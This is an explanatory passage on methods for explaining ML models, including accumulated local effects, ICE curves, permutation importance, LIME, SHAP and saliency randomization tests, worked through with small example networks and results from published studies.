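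ALE(x1) = ∫ E[∂F/∂x1 at (z, X_rest) | X1 = z] dz − constant, with z running from the lowest value of x1 in the data up to x1

To estimate the curve, one cuts the range of x1 into K bins with boundaries z_0, z_1, ..., z_K, usually so that each bin holds about the same number of rows. For every row in a bin, the network runs twice, with x1 moved first to the upper and then to the lower boundary of that bin and the other features left alone. The average difference between the two outputs is the local effect in the bin. Adding up the local effects from left to right gives

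ALE(x1) ≈ Σ_(k ≤ k(x1)) (1/n_k) · Σ_(i in bin k) [F(z_k, x_i,rest) − F(z_(k−1), x_i,rest)] − constant

where n_k is the number of rows in bin k and k(x1) is the bin that contains x1. The constant centers the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

For the same f and five rows, bin boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 put one row in each bin. The fourth bin holds (0.7, 0.7), so its difference is f(0.8, 0.7) − f(0.6, 0.7) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The five differences are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and adding them up gives a curve that passes through 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at the upper bin boundaries. Before centering, these values equal max(0, x1 − 0.5). They match the integrated gradients of f with (0, 0) as the baseline, because the data happen to lie on the straight line along which that method integrates the gradient.

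Subtraction is what keeps the features apart. Apley and Zhu illustrate this with the function x1 + x2². Moving x1 from one boundary to the next changes the output by

(z_k + x2²) − (z_(k−1) + x2²) = z_k − z_(k−1)

so x2 drops out, however strongly it correlates with x1. The conditional plot would keep the average of x2² among rows with that x1. More generally, if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, ALE and partial dependence both recover each function up to a constant.

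| Curve | f, as x1 varies | g, as x1 varies | g, as x2 varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x1²/2 | max(0, 2x1 − 1) | 0.25 |
| Conditional plot | max(0, 2x1 − 1) | max(0, 2x1 − 1) | max(0, 2x2 − 1) |
| ALE before centering | max(0, x1 − 0.5) | max(0, 2x1 − 1) | 0 |

ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two runs of the network per row, however many bins there are, while partial dependence needs one run per row for every value on the grid. In Apley and Zhu's test, with 100 bins or grid values and about 17,000 rows, a partial dependence plot took about five seconds on a laptop for one feature and about eight minutes for a pair of features. The ALE plots took less than a second each. For neural networks, an estimator that uses the gradient directly is faster still.

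### How much extrapolation matters in trained models

Apley and Zhu tested partial dependence and ALE curves on neural networks with ten hidden neurons. They generated 200 points close to the line x1 = x2, with an output of x1 + x2² plus noise, trained a network, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The networks explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, roughly the most that the noise allowed. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line and parabola every time. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use for understanding the true effects, and an analyst could not have detected this from the networks' accuracy.

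The experiment compared the partial dependence curves with the formula that generated the data. The 50 networks may have behaved differently in the corners away from the line, where there was no data. If so, each curve correctly averaged its own network's outputs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using partial dependence to learn about the data when features are correlated, but much weaker evidence that partial dependence misrepresents the network.

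The same distinction matters for Apley and Zhu's real example, a network that predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington from 11 features. The ALE curve for "feeling temperature" rises until about 26 °C and then falls, while the partial dependence curve keeps rising, even above 40 °C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense, but that only makes it plausible. A better reason to prefer it is that the partial dependence curve at 40 °C averages the network's predictions over all 17,393 hours, including January hours in which the feature for actual temperature still has its winter value.

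The error of partial dependence varies with the model. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 and the output was x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 plus noise. They compared each estimated curve with the correct curve of the same kind. For well-tuned boosted trees, the systematic error of partial dependence on x1 fell only from 0.54 with 1,250 rows to 0.42 with 10,000, while the error of ALE fell from 0.15 to 0.05. For a model made of smooth functions of single features and pairs, the error of partial dependence was only 0.02 with 10,000 rows. That model's form matched the formula, so it probably extrapolated well, whereas the predictions of trees level off where the data end.

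ALE still evaluates the network outside the data, but only within a bin's width of it. The calculation for f, for example, used the point (0.8, 0.7), which never occurs. ALE gives f and g different curves only because it measures the slopes just off the diagonal, where there are no data to check which network is closer to the truth. Apley and Zhu deliberately added enough noise to their 200 points to make the two effects distinguishable.

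An ALE curve also adds up small changes measured on different rows, each close to that row's actual values, so its total rise can differ from the effect of changing the feature by the same amount in a single row. For f, the curve for x1 rises by 0.5 between 0 and 1, but raising x1 from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 0.2 with x2 fixed at 0.2, and by 0.9 with x2 fixed at 0.9.

### Effects that cancel out

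All the averaged curves can hide interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows from the formula

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·[x3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if x3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for x2 is therefore +5 in half the rows and −5 in the other half. At x2 = 1, the predictions split into a group near 5 and a group near −5, which average about zero. When Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted trees to these data, the partial dependence plot for x2 was almost flat, while the ICE curves formed a clear X. The average for x3 was flat as well, because crossing zero raises the output where x2 is positive and lowers it where x2 is negative. The two features that account for almost everything predictable in y both looked irrelevant.

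ALE doesn't help here. The features are independent, so every bin contains as many local effects near +5 as near −5, and the accumulated curve is flat too.

ICE curves that aren't parallel indicate an interaction. Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues subtract each curve's value at a common point, usually the feature's lowest value. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) also recommends this anchoring. Another option is to plot the slopes of the curves. In the example, the slopes for x3 differed between rows only where x3 was within about 0.025 of zero, the point where the formula switches.

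The same cancellation can occur in real data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a tree-based model to data from a trial of 156 depressed patients treated with either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Partial dependence showed no difference between the treatments, but switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted scores by up to 3 points in either direction, almost a fifth of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

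Goldstein and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict tasters' ratings of 5,000 white wines from 11 chemical measurements. On average, the predicted rating rose steadily with pH, but many curves for wines low in alcohol fell at first and then rose. They had marked each curve at the wine's actual pH, and no marks lay on the rising part of these curves, so the rise was extrapolation. ICE curves use the same unrealistic inputs as partial dependence, but the marks show where this happens.

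An interaction that the network has learned may not exist in the world. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which the feature of interest had no interactions, trained the same type of model on each, and hid the real ICE plot among the 19 simulated ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial but easy to confuse with a simulated one for the wine data, so the network could have produced much of the wine pattern without any true interaction.

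A plot can also show two features together. For the bike rentals, Apley and Zhu drew an ALE surface for hour and weather, with the separate effects of the two features removed. It ranged from about −50 to +60 rentals, almost as wide a range as the effect of weather alone, and showed that bad weather reduced rentals most at rush hour. Such a surface can mislead if read without the separate effects. Around midnight it rises as the weather worsens, although the total predicted rentals fall with worsening weather at every hour.

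When features interact and are correlated, the partial dependence and ALE curves for a single feature can differ without either being wrong. Suppose the model returns x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x1 is zero everywhere, because x2 averages zero. The local effect of x1 is x2, which averages ρ·x1 among rows with that value of x1, so the ALE curve is ½ρ(x1² − 1), a U shape if ρ is positive. Apley and Zhu see no clear reason to prefer either curve and advise looking at the two features together.

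### How uncertain the curves are

A different sample of rows would give a somewhat different curve for the same network, which Heiß and colleagues call estimation variance. Training on a different sample would give a different network and so a different curve, which they call model variance. Partial dependence averages over all n rows at every point, so its estimation variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. ALE averages only within each of its K bins, so its estimation variance shrinks roughly in proportion to K/n.

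This makes ALE more sensitive to small samples than partial dependence. In the simulation with correlated features, Heiß and colleagues first trained overfitted boosted trees on all 1,250 rows and computed the curves from those same rows. They then trained the trees on 1,000 rows and computed the curves from the other 250. The variance of the ALE curve for x2 rose from 0.10 to 0.60, while the variance of the partial dependence curve rose only from 0.23 to 0.24. Empty bins also add a systematic error. Wider bins would contain more rows, but they make the curve coarser and move each row further from its actual value.

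The usual way to put an uncertainty band around an ALE curve is to bootstrap it, which means drawing n rows at random with replacement, recomputing the curve, repeating this many times, and taking the range that contains, say, 95% of the curves. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, explains that the bin boundaries come from the data, so each new sample would have different bins and the curves couldn't be combined. The bins should therefore be set once, from the full dataset, and kept for every sample. Okoli rejects one software package's shortcut of deriving the band from the t distribution, because there is no reason to think that ALE values follow it.

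Most software computes the band by resampling the rows while keeping the model fixed, which captures only the estimation variance. This is enough to describe one particular network, but for conclusions about the world, the band should also include the differences between trained models. Okoli therefore retrains the model on every bootstrap sample when the dataset is too small to set some rows aside, which he thinks is likely below about 2,000 rows. If a feature has no interactions in the network, every row in a bin gives the same difference, so the fixed-model band has zero width before centering, even if retraining would change the curve considerably. Neither band covers deliberate changes to the data or the model, which Baniecki and colleagues study separately.

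Practitioners also disagree about whether to compute the curves from training rows or held-out rows, because a model may have overfitted the training rows. Heiß and colleagues found no meaningful bias from using training rows, even for overfitted models, and the larger sample usually made the curves more accurate. They tested only boosted trees and additive models, not neural networks. For overfitted models, it often helped to train five models in cross-validation, compute each one's curve on the rows it hadn't seen, and average the curves. The averaged curve is less noisy, but because it combines five models, it may not accurately describe the one in use.

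## How feature importance is computed and where it misleads

Some feature importance methods compute scores from the network's errors, some from its weights, and others from averaged explanations of single predictions. Their rankings can disagree widely when features are correlated. The networks f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1) show why, again on data where x1 and x2 are always equal and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

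### Permutation importance

Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced the best-known measure of feature importance for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, so some rows are left over to test it. Breiman shuffled one feature's values among these rows, ran the rows through the trees again, and recorded how much the error rate rose. Shuffling keeps the feature's range of values but breaks its link with the label. In one of his examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest trained on that issue alone was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as often as the forest trained on all 16.

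The method works for any model F and any loss L, a measure of how wrong a prediction is:

PI_j = (1/n) · Σ_i [L(y_i, F(x_i with feature j shuffled)) − L(y_i, F(x_i))]

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, note that researchers tested neural networks in a similar way in the late 1990s, by adding noise to the inputs. Their measure, model reliance, is the loss after shuffling a feature divided by the original loss. A value of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means it has no effect. They pair each row with the feature value of every other row and average the loss over all n(n − 1) pairs, so the result doesn't depend on a particular shuffle.

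Suppose the labels for f and g are exactly max(0, 2t − 1), where t is the shared value of the two features. Both networks then start with an error of zero, so we have to use the difference in loss instead of the ratio. Shuffling x1 replaces it with an independent value s, and the mean squared error of f becomes

E[(max(0, s + t − 1) − max(0, 2t − 1))²] = 1/12 + 1/6 − 17/96 = 7/96 ≈ 0.073

where the first two terms are the averages of the two squares and the last is twice the average of the product. Shuffling x2 gives the same result by symmetry. For g, shuffling x1 raises the error to 5/24, or about 0.208, and shuffling x2 does nothing. Permutation importance therefore separates the two networks correctly.

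However, a feature can score zero even when the model uses it, because permutation importance measures how much a feature helps accuracy rather than how much the output depends on it. Suppose the label is x1 but an overfitted model returns x1 + z, where z is a noise feature. Shuffling z replaces one noise value with another, so the average error stays the same and z scores zero, although every prediction depends on it.

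### Scores read from the weights

Older scores for neural networks use only the weights. They were designed for networks with one hidden layer, in which w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden neuron j and v_j is the weight from that neuron to the output. Garson's method, from 1991, divides the size of each neuron's output weight among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their weights:

G_i = Σ_j |v_j| · |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|

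The scores are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Olden's connection weights, a later alternative, keep the signs and simply add up the products along each route from input to output:

O_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j

Both methods work for our two networks. Garson's method gives 50% to each feature of f and 100% to x1 in g, and the connection weights are (1, 1) for f and (2, 0) for g. But both methods can fail on slightly larger networks. In max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − max(0, x2), the last two neurons cancel, so x2 has no effect. Garson's method still gives x2 two thirds of the importance because it ignores the signs of the weights. The connection weights correctly give x2 zero. But they also give it zero in max(0, x2) + max(0, −x2), which equals the absolute value of x2 and so depends only on x2.

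Garson's scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function. The network max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) gives each feature 50%. Rewriting it as ½·max(0, 2x1) + max(0, x2) leaves every output unchanged, but x1's score falls to about 33%. The connection-weight scores are (1, 1) in both cases.

Neither method uses the data or the biases. If x1 never exceeds 1 in the data, the network max(0, x1 − 5) always returns zero, yet both methods assign importance to x1. The scores also depend on the features' units. Recording a length in centimeters instead of meters makes the weight needed for the same prediction 100 times smaller, which lowers the feature's connection weight score by the same factor. Standardizing the features before training addresses this, but not the problems with signs and biases.

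### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behavior around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The program first creates many altered copies of the input. For a text it deletes random words, for an image it hides random patches, and for a table it draws new values for the columns. It then runs the network on each copy and gives the copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the outputs by minimizing

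Σ_z π(z) · (F(z) − b − Σ_j c_j·z_j)²

where z is a copy, π(z) is its weight and z_j is 1 if the copy keeps feature j and 0 if not. A penalty or a limit on the number of features keeps the explanation short. The coefficients c_j are the attributions.

For f at (1, 1), with hidden features set to zero, there are four possible copies. The network returns 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5. If the copy with both features hidden has zero weight because it is too far away, both coefficients become 1. The coefficients therefore depend on how quickly the weight falls with distance, and nothing in the network determines that choice. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of local neighborhood as part of the definition of LIME.

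Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, suggest that LIME avoids extrapolation because it stays near the data, but this depends on the kind of copies it makes. Hiding one feature of f creates the input (1, 0), which is as unrealistic as anything shuffling produces. Hooker and Mentch also point out that local methods in general can miss a jump in a network's output. If the jump lies between groups of data points, the output may look flat around every point, even though the predictions differ greatly between the groups.

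### Shapley values and the global ranking

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, attributes each prediction with the Shapley value, the rule from the first section that reveals features one at a time and averages over the orders. *shapr* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first proposing this use of it in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper made it popular in 2017. The value of feature j is

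φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

The marginal version draws values for the unknown features from the dataset, regardless of what is known. For f at (1, 1), the average output with nothing known is 0.25. With x1 = 1 known, f returns x2, which averages 0.5, and with both known it returns 1. Feature x1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if second, so it gets the average, 0.375, as does x2. For g, x1 adds 0.75 in either order and x2 adds nothing, which gives (0.75, 0). Both pairs sum to 0.75, the output minus its average, as completeness requires.

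*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways to draw the unknown features "regardless of what is known". They can be drawn together from one row, as above, or each one separately. Separate draws break the link between x1 and x2 even when both are unknown, which lowers the starting average of f from 0.25 to 1/6 and gives each feature about 0.417. Analysts in the study rated this variant the clearest, but their ratings don't measure whether it is faithful.

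The exact formula quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 30 features there are about a billion sets, and each needs its own average. Programs instead sample random orders or use a regression much like LIME's. Sarpong and Commey explain that certain weighted linear regressions give exactly the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP uses weights that depend on the number of known features instead of the distance from the input, and it forces the fit to be exact when all features or none are known.

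To get a global ranking, one computes the values for many rows and averages their sizes:

I_j = (1/n) · Σ_i |φ_j(x_i)|

Without the absolute values, positive and negative attributions would cancel. In g, for example, the attributions of x1 average zero over the data, although x1 is the only feature the network uses. Averaging the absolute values gives x1 a score of 9/32, or about 0.281, and x2 a score of zero. In f, each feature scores 9/64, or about 0.141.

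This average measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not that improves the predictions. The noise feature z above, which had a permutation importance of zero, gets a positive score here. Rankings by mean absolute SHAP value and by permutation importance can therefore disagree even if the features are independent and both rankings are computed correctly.

Another approach applies the Shapley formula to the loss instead of the output. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, defines the value of a set of known features by how well they predict the network's own output:

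V(S) = −E[(F(X) − v(S))²]

The resulting scores are never negative and sum to the variance of the output. They compare predictions with F(X) rather than with the labels, so z would still get a positive score.

### Marginal or conditional

Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown features from rows that match the known ones. As the first section showed, it can't distinguish the two networks. At (1, 1) it gives every feature 0.375, even x2 in g.

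Permutation importance also has a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among rows that agree on all other features. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth, where one might ask how much the model relies on information that only wealth provides. In our data, rows that agree on x2 also agree on x1, so shuffling changes nothing and every feature scores zero.

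| Measure | f: x1 | f: x2 | g: x1 | g: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.208 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Mean absolute marginal SHAP | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.281 | 0 |
| Mean absolute conditional SHAP | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

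Both conditional measures use only realistic inputs, but conditional SHAP divides credit for shared information among the features that carry it, while conditional permutation credits a feature only for what it adds to all the others. It would be wrong to conclude from conditional permutation's zeros that g uses neither feature, or from conditional SHAP that g uses both.

The last column shows the main argument for the marginal version of SHAP, which is that it gives x2 zero credit in g. The conditional version credits x2 even though the model ignores it, and both Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi objected to this. Gnasso prefers the conditional version for his own purpose but grants that the marginal one has a principled causal interpretation, since it shows how the output responds when someone sets a feature to a new value. The marginal version is also easier to compute,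 because the conditional version needs an estimate of how the unknown features are distributed for every possible set of known ones. Any error in those estimates affects the explanation, even though the error doesn't come from the network.

Defenders of the conditional version object to the unrealistic inputs, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The paper fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to 506 records of house values around Boston, and explained it with SHAP. One house had a recorded value of $8,800 and a predicted value of $6,000, but SHAP credited its property tax rate with +$448,000. One of the predictions averaged to get this number was −$1 million. The paper concludes that the SHAP values are unreliable. They may be quite accurate as an account of the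 regression, because the formula does return such numbers for those inputs, but they are of almost no use to a home buyer or a city planner. The effect was small for the neural network and the random forest fitted to the same data.

A positive argument for conditional values, quoted in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), is that they reflect the model's dependence on the information a feature communicates, "rather than its algebraic dependence". Under this view, x2 deserves credit in g because anyone who knows x2 can predict the output perfectly. But a feature that carried the same information and was never connected to the network would also predict the output perfectly.

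Gnasso concludes that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is preferable for every purpose, much as Chen and colleagues did in 2020. The marginal forms of I_j and PI_j are in principle the right measures of what the network depends on, but they rest partly on outputs that have not been tested against data. In practice, the software's default often determines which version people use, even if they have never heard of the dispute. Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP program for tree-based models, use the marginal version by default.

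Users also rarely see how uncertain the scores are. According to Gnasso, existing packages for conditional Shapley importance don't provide confidence intervals with established coverage. He proposes a method that does. In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows each, its 95% intervals contained the correct value 91 to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. This was an easy test, because the model was linear and its five features were independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree.

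### How shuffling affects correlated features

Breiman had already noticed that correlated features complicate his measure. In a dataset on diabetes, the second feature ranked highest and the eighth came next. But adding the eighth to a forest that had only the second reduced the error from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the eighth largely repeated the second. Adding the lower-ranked sixth instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that if two features are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one increases the error by the same amount, even though leaving one out from the start would not make the model less accurate.

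Hooker and Mentch argued that the problem goes further and that shuffling can inflate the scores of correlated features. The published version of their paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, names the cause in its title. For the test, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula with ten features, each spread uniformly between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

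In the simulations, all the features were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. Each simulation trained random forests, linear models and neural networks with 20 hidden neurons on 2,000 rows, then ranked the features by permutation importance. The ranks were averaged over repeated simulations.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, they proved that the expected importance of a feature, summed over the rows, is

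2·β_j² · Σ_i (x_ij − average of x_j)²

where β_j is the feature's coefficient. Correlation with other features doesn't appear in this formula, so x1 and x2 should tie with x3, x4 and x5. When the features were independent, all three kinds of model produced the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9 the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient.

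To find out why the scores were inflated, Hooker and Mentch simplified the problem to y = x1 + noise, with an irrelevant feature x2 that had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Shuffling moved many points into the two corners where one feature is high and the other low, which contained almost no training data. There, the trees of a forest averaged data from either end of the diagonal along which the training data lay, so the prediction changed with x2 even though y did not. The neural networks were not consistently biased in this way, but their predictions in the corners varied much more from one trained network to the next, and Hooker and Mentch attribute the networks' inflated scores to this variation.

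The result for neural networks may not be general. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with different software and found that shuffling again inflated the forests' scores for x1 and x2, while the neural networks' scores stayed close to the values for independent features. The networks explained about 99% of the variance on new data, and they probably extrapolated well because they had learned something very close to the linear formula. On the Boston housing data, however, shuffling inflated some of the neural network's scores. The score for highway access was about 300% higher than with shuffling restricted to realistic values, although highway access and the tax rate ranked at the top either way.

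Both papers compare permutation importance with the formula that generated the data, as Apley and Zhu did when they tested partial dependence. They therefore show that permutation importance can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data, but they don't show that it misrepresents the model.

### Alternatives to shuffling

Hooker and Mentch recommend four replacements. Conditional permutation draws new values of the feature that fit the other features in the row. The other three methods drop the feature, shuffle it in the training data, or replace it there with conditional draws, then train a second model and measure how much worse it does. None of the four requires a model to predict far from its training data.

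In the ten-feature test, the four methods agreed for all three kinds of model. But they gave x1 and x2 lower importance when the two were correlated, so they didn't reproduce the tie with x3, x4 and x5 either. The scores fall because each of the two features can stand in for most of what the other contributes, and Hooker and Mentch say this is to be expected. Borgonovo and colleagues go further and treat the conditional score as the correct answer. With a correlation of 0.9, that score is about 0.033 for x1 and 0.176 for x3, although both have a coefficient of 1. Both groups agree that shuffling goes wrong, but they measure its error against different standards.

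Hooker and Mentch also tried retraining on the hourly bike rental records from the previous section, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's measure but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest, presumably because the "feeling temperature" contains nearly the same information. An analyst who kept only the top features from Breiman's measure might have chosen temperature over the year, even though the year would have been harder to replace with other features.

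Fisher and colleagues point out that a retraining score, which compares two models, doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. If we drop x1 and train g again, the new network can learn max(0, 2x2 − 1) and make no errors, so x1 scores zero even though the original g depends on x1 alone. The score shows whether we need to collect x1, which is useful before buying a sensor or ordering a medical test, but it doesn't explain the network already in use. It also requires training another network for every feature.

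Conditional permutation keeps the original network, but it requires an estimate of which values are realistic. Rows that match exactly on the other features are rare when features are continuous. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from all the others, shuffling only the prediction errors, and adding them back. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still produce values outside the feature's range. They instead convert each feature to a normal distribution using the ranks of its values, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the result back. They proved that the new rows follow the same distribution as the data if the converted features are jointly normal. In the ten-feature test, the neural networks' scores nearly matched the correct conditional values.

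Hooker and Mentch's most reliable check for shared information is to remove or shuffle correlated features as a pair and then retrain. Shuffling the pair can help even without retraining. If we move x1 and x2 to another row together, every input stays realistic, so neither model has to extrapolate, and the error of both f and g rises to 5/24. This shows that the pair matters, which conditional permutation did not reveal. But it can't show that g uses only x1, because x1 and x2 are equal in every row of the data.

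## Randomization tests of saliency maps

We can check an explanation of a network as small as f or g against its formula, but this is impossible for an image classifier with millions of weights. Adebayo and colleagues proposed an indirect check that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. We change the network drastically and see whether the explanation changes too. If it stays the same, it cannot be explaining the network.

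The idea comes from statistical randomization tests, which compare a real experiment with a randomized copy. Every explanation method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. An invariance makes a method unsuitable only for tasks that depend on what was changed. An engineer debugging a network needs a map that depends on the weights, because they hold everything the network has learned. Similarly, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

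Passing a randomization test is much weaker evidence about a saliency method than failing one. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used a network's weights as the seed for a picture of random noise would pass, because the picture would change completely whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing about the network.

### Randomizing the weights

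The weight test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a network with the same architecture but random weights. For the linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so changing the weights changes the map. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training a second network.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight randomization test in two ways. Cascading randomization randomizes the layer nearest the output, then one more layer at a time until no learned weights remain. Independent randomization randomizes only one layer, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

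The tests on photographs used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet whose top five guesses include the correct label for 93.9% of test images, and randomized it in 17 blocks. Other tests used small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. One type of small network had two convolutional layers, and the other had only fully connected layers. The new weights came from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

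### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two of these are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. One version keeps the signs of the attributions and the other takes absolute values first. The two versions can give opposite results. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have an absolute rank correlation of 1 and a signed one of −1.

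The other two measures compare the maps as pictures. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, here 5 pixels wide. The last measure correlates the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients, or HOGs, which record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within cells of 16 × 16 pixels. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the derivative of the network.

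To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero. This comparison doesn't show how high two unrelated maps would score if both followed the outlines of the same photograph.

A method can pass or fail a randomization test depending on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a compact transformer for medical images, randomized all of the network's weights and compared the maps from before and after by cosine similarity, among other measures. RISE scored almost 1, which suggests that its maps had hardly changed, but the ranking of the patches had deteriorated. For a map that the network produces as part of its own prediction, the cosine was 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give (0.10). Cosine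 similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values because all the scores lie near a common average. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.995 even though their order is reversed.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized more of the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every architecture and dataset tested, with maps that stayed the same however much of the network was random. Randomizing any single layer also left their maps almost unchanged.

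Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, and then to the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist shown the second map would not be able to tell from it that the network had learned nothing.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In one photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomized. The maps also remained similar to the originals as measured by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, had become arbitrary. Many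 people display these maps as absolute values, which hides this change.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as those of the two methods that failed.

### Randomizing the labels

The label test keeps the architecture but changes what the network learns. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained networks until their predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Because these labels are unrelated to what the images show, such a network has to memorize the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

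Unlike a network with random weights, a network trained on shuffled labels has learned something, so the test can distinguish a map's dependence on the labels from its dependence on the weights. A map could in principle depend on the weights but look the same for any network that fits its training data well, whatever the labels.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, again mainly the signs changed, and the digit remained easy to recognize. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations, even though the network had memorized random labels.

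### Why products with the input keep its shape

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and one version of LRP approximate gradient times input in ReLU networks. Adebayo and colleagues isolated the effect of multiplying by the input without using a network. They multiplied an image by two different sets of random numbers in place of the gradient and compared the results. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially when most of its pixels were zero, as in MNIST.

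To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 20% of an image's pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, and the image is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random numbers that are as likely to be negative as positive. The background pixels are zero in both products, so they tie for the lowest absolute value. As a result, the absolute rank correlation between the products is about 0.98, while the signed correlation is zero on average. Integrated gradients showed the same difference between absolute and signed correlations. For sparse images, a high absolute correlation shows little more than that the same pixels are black in both maps.

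Adebayo and colleagues also worked out the maps for a linear model, f(x) = w·x. The derivative with respect to x_i is w_i at every point between the baseline x′ and the input x, so integrated gradients give

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · w_i

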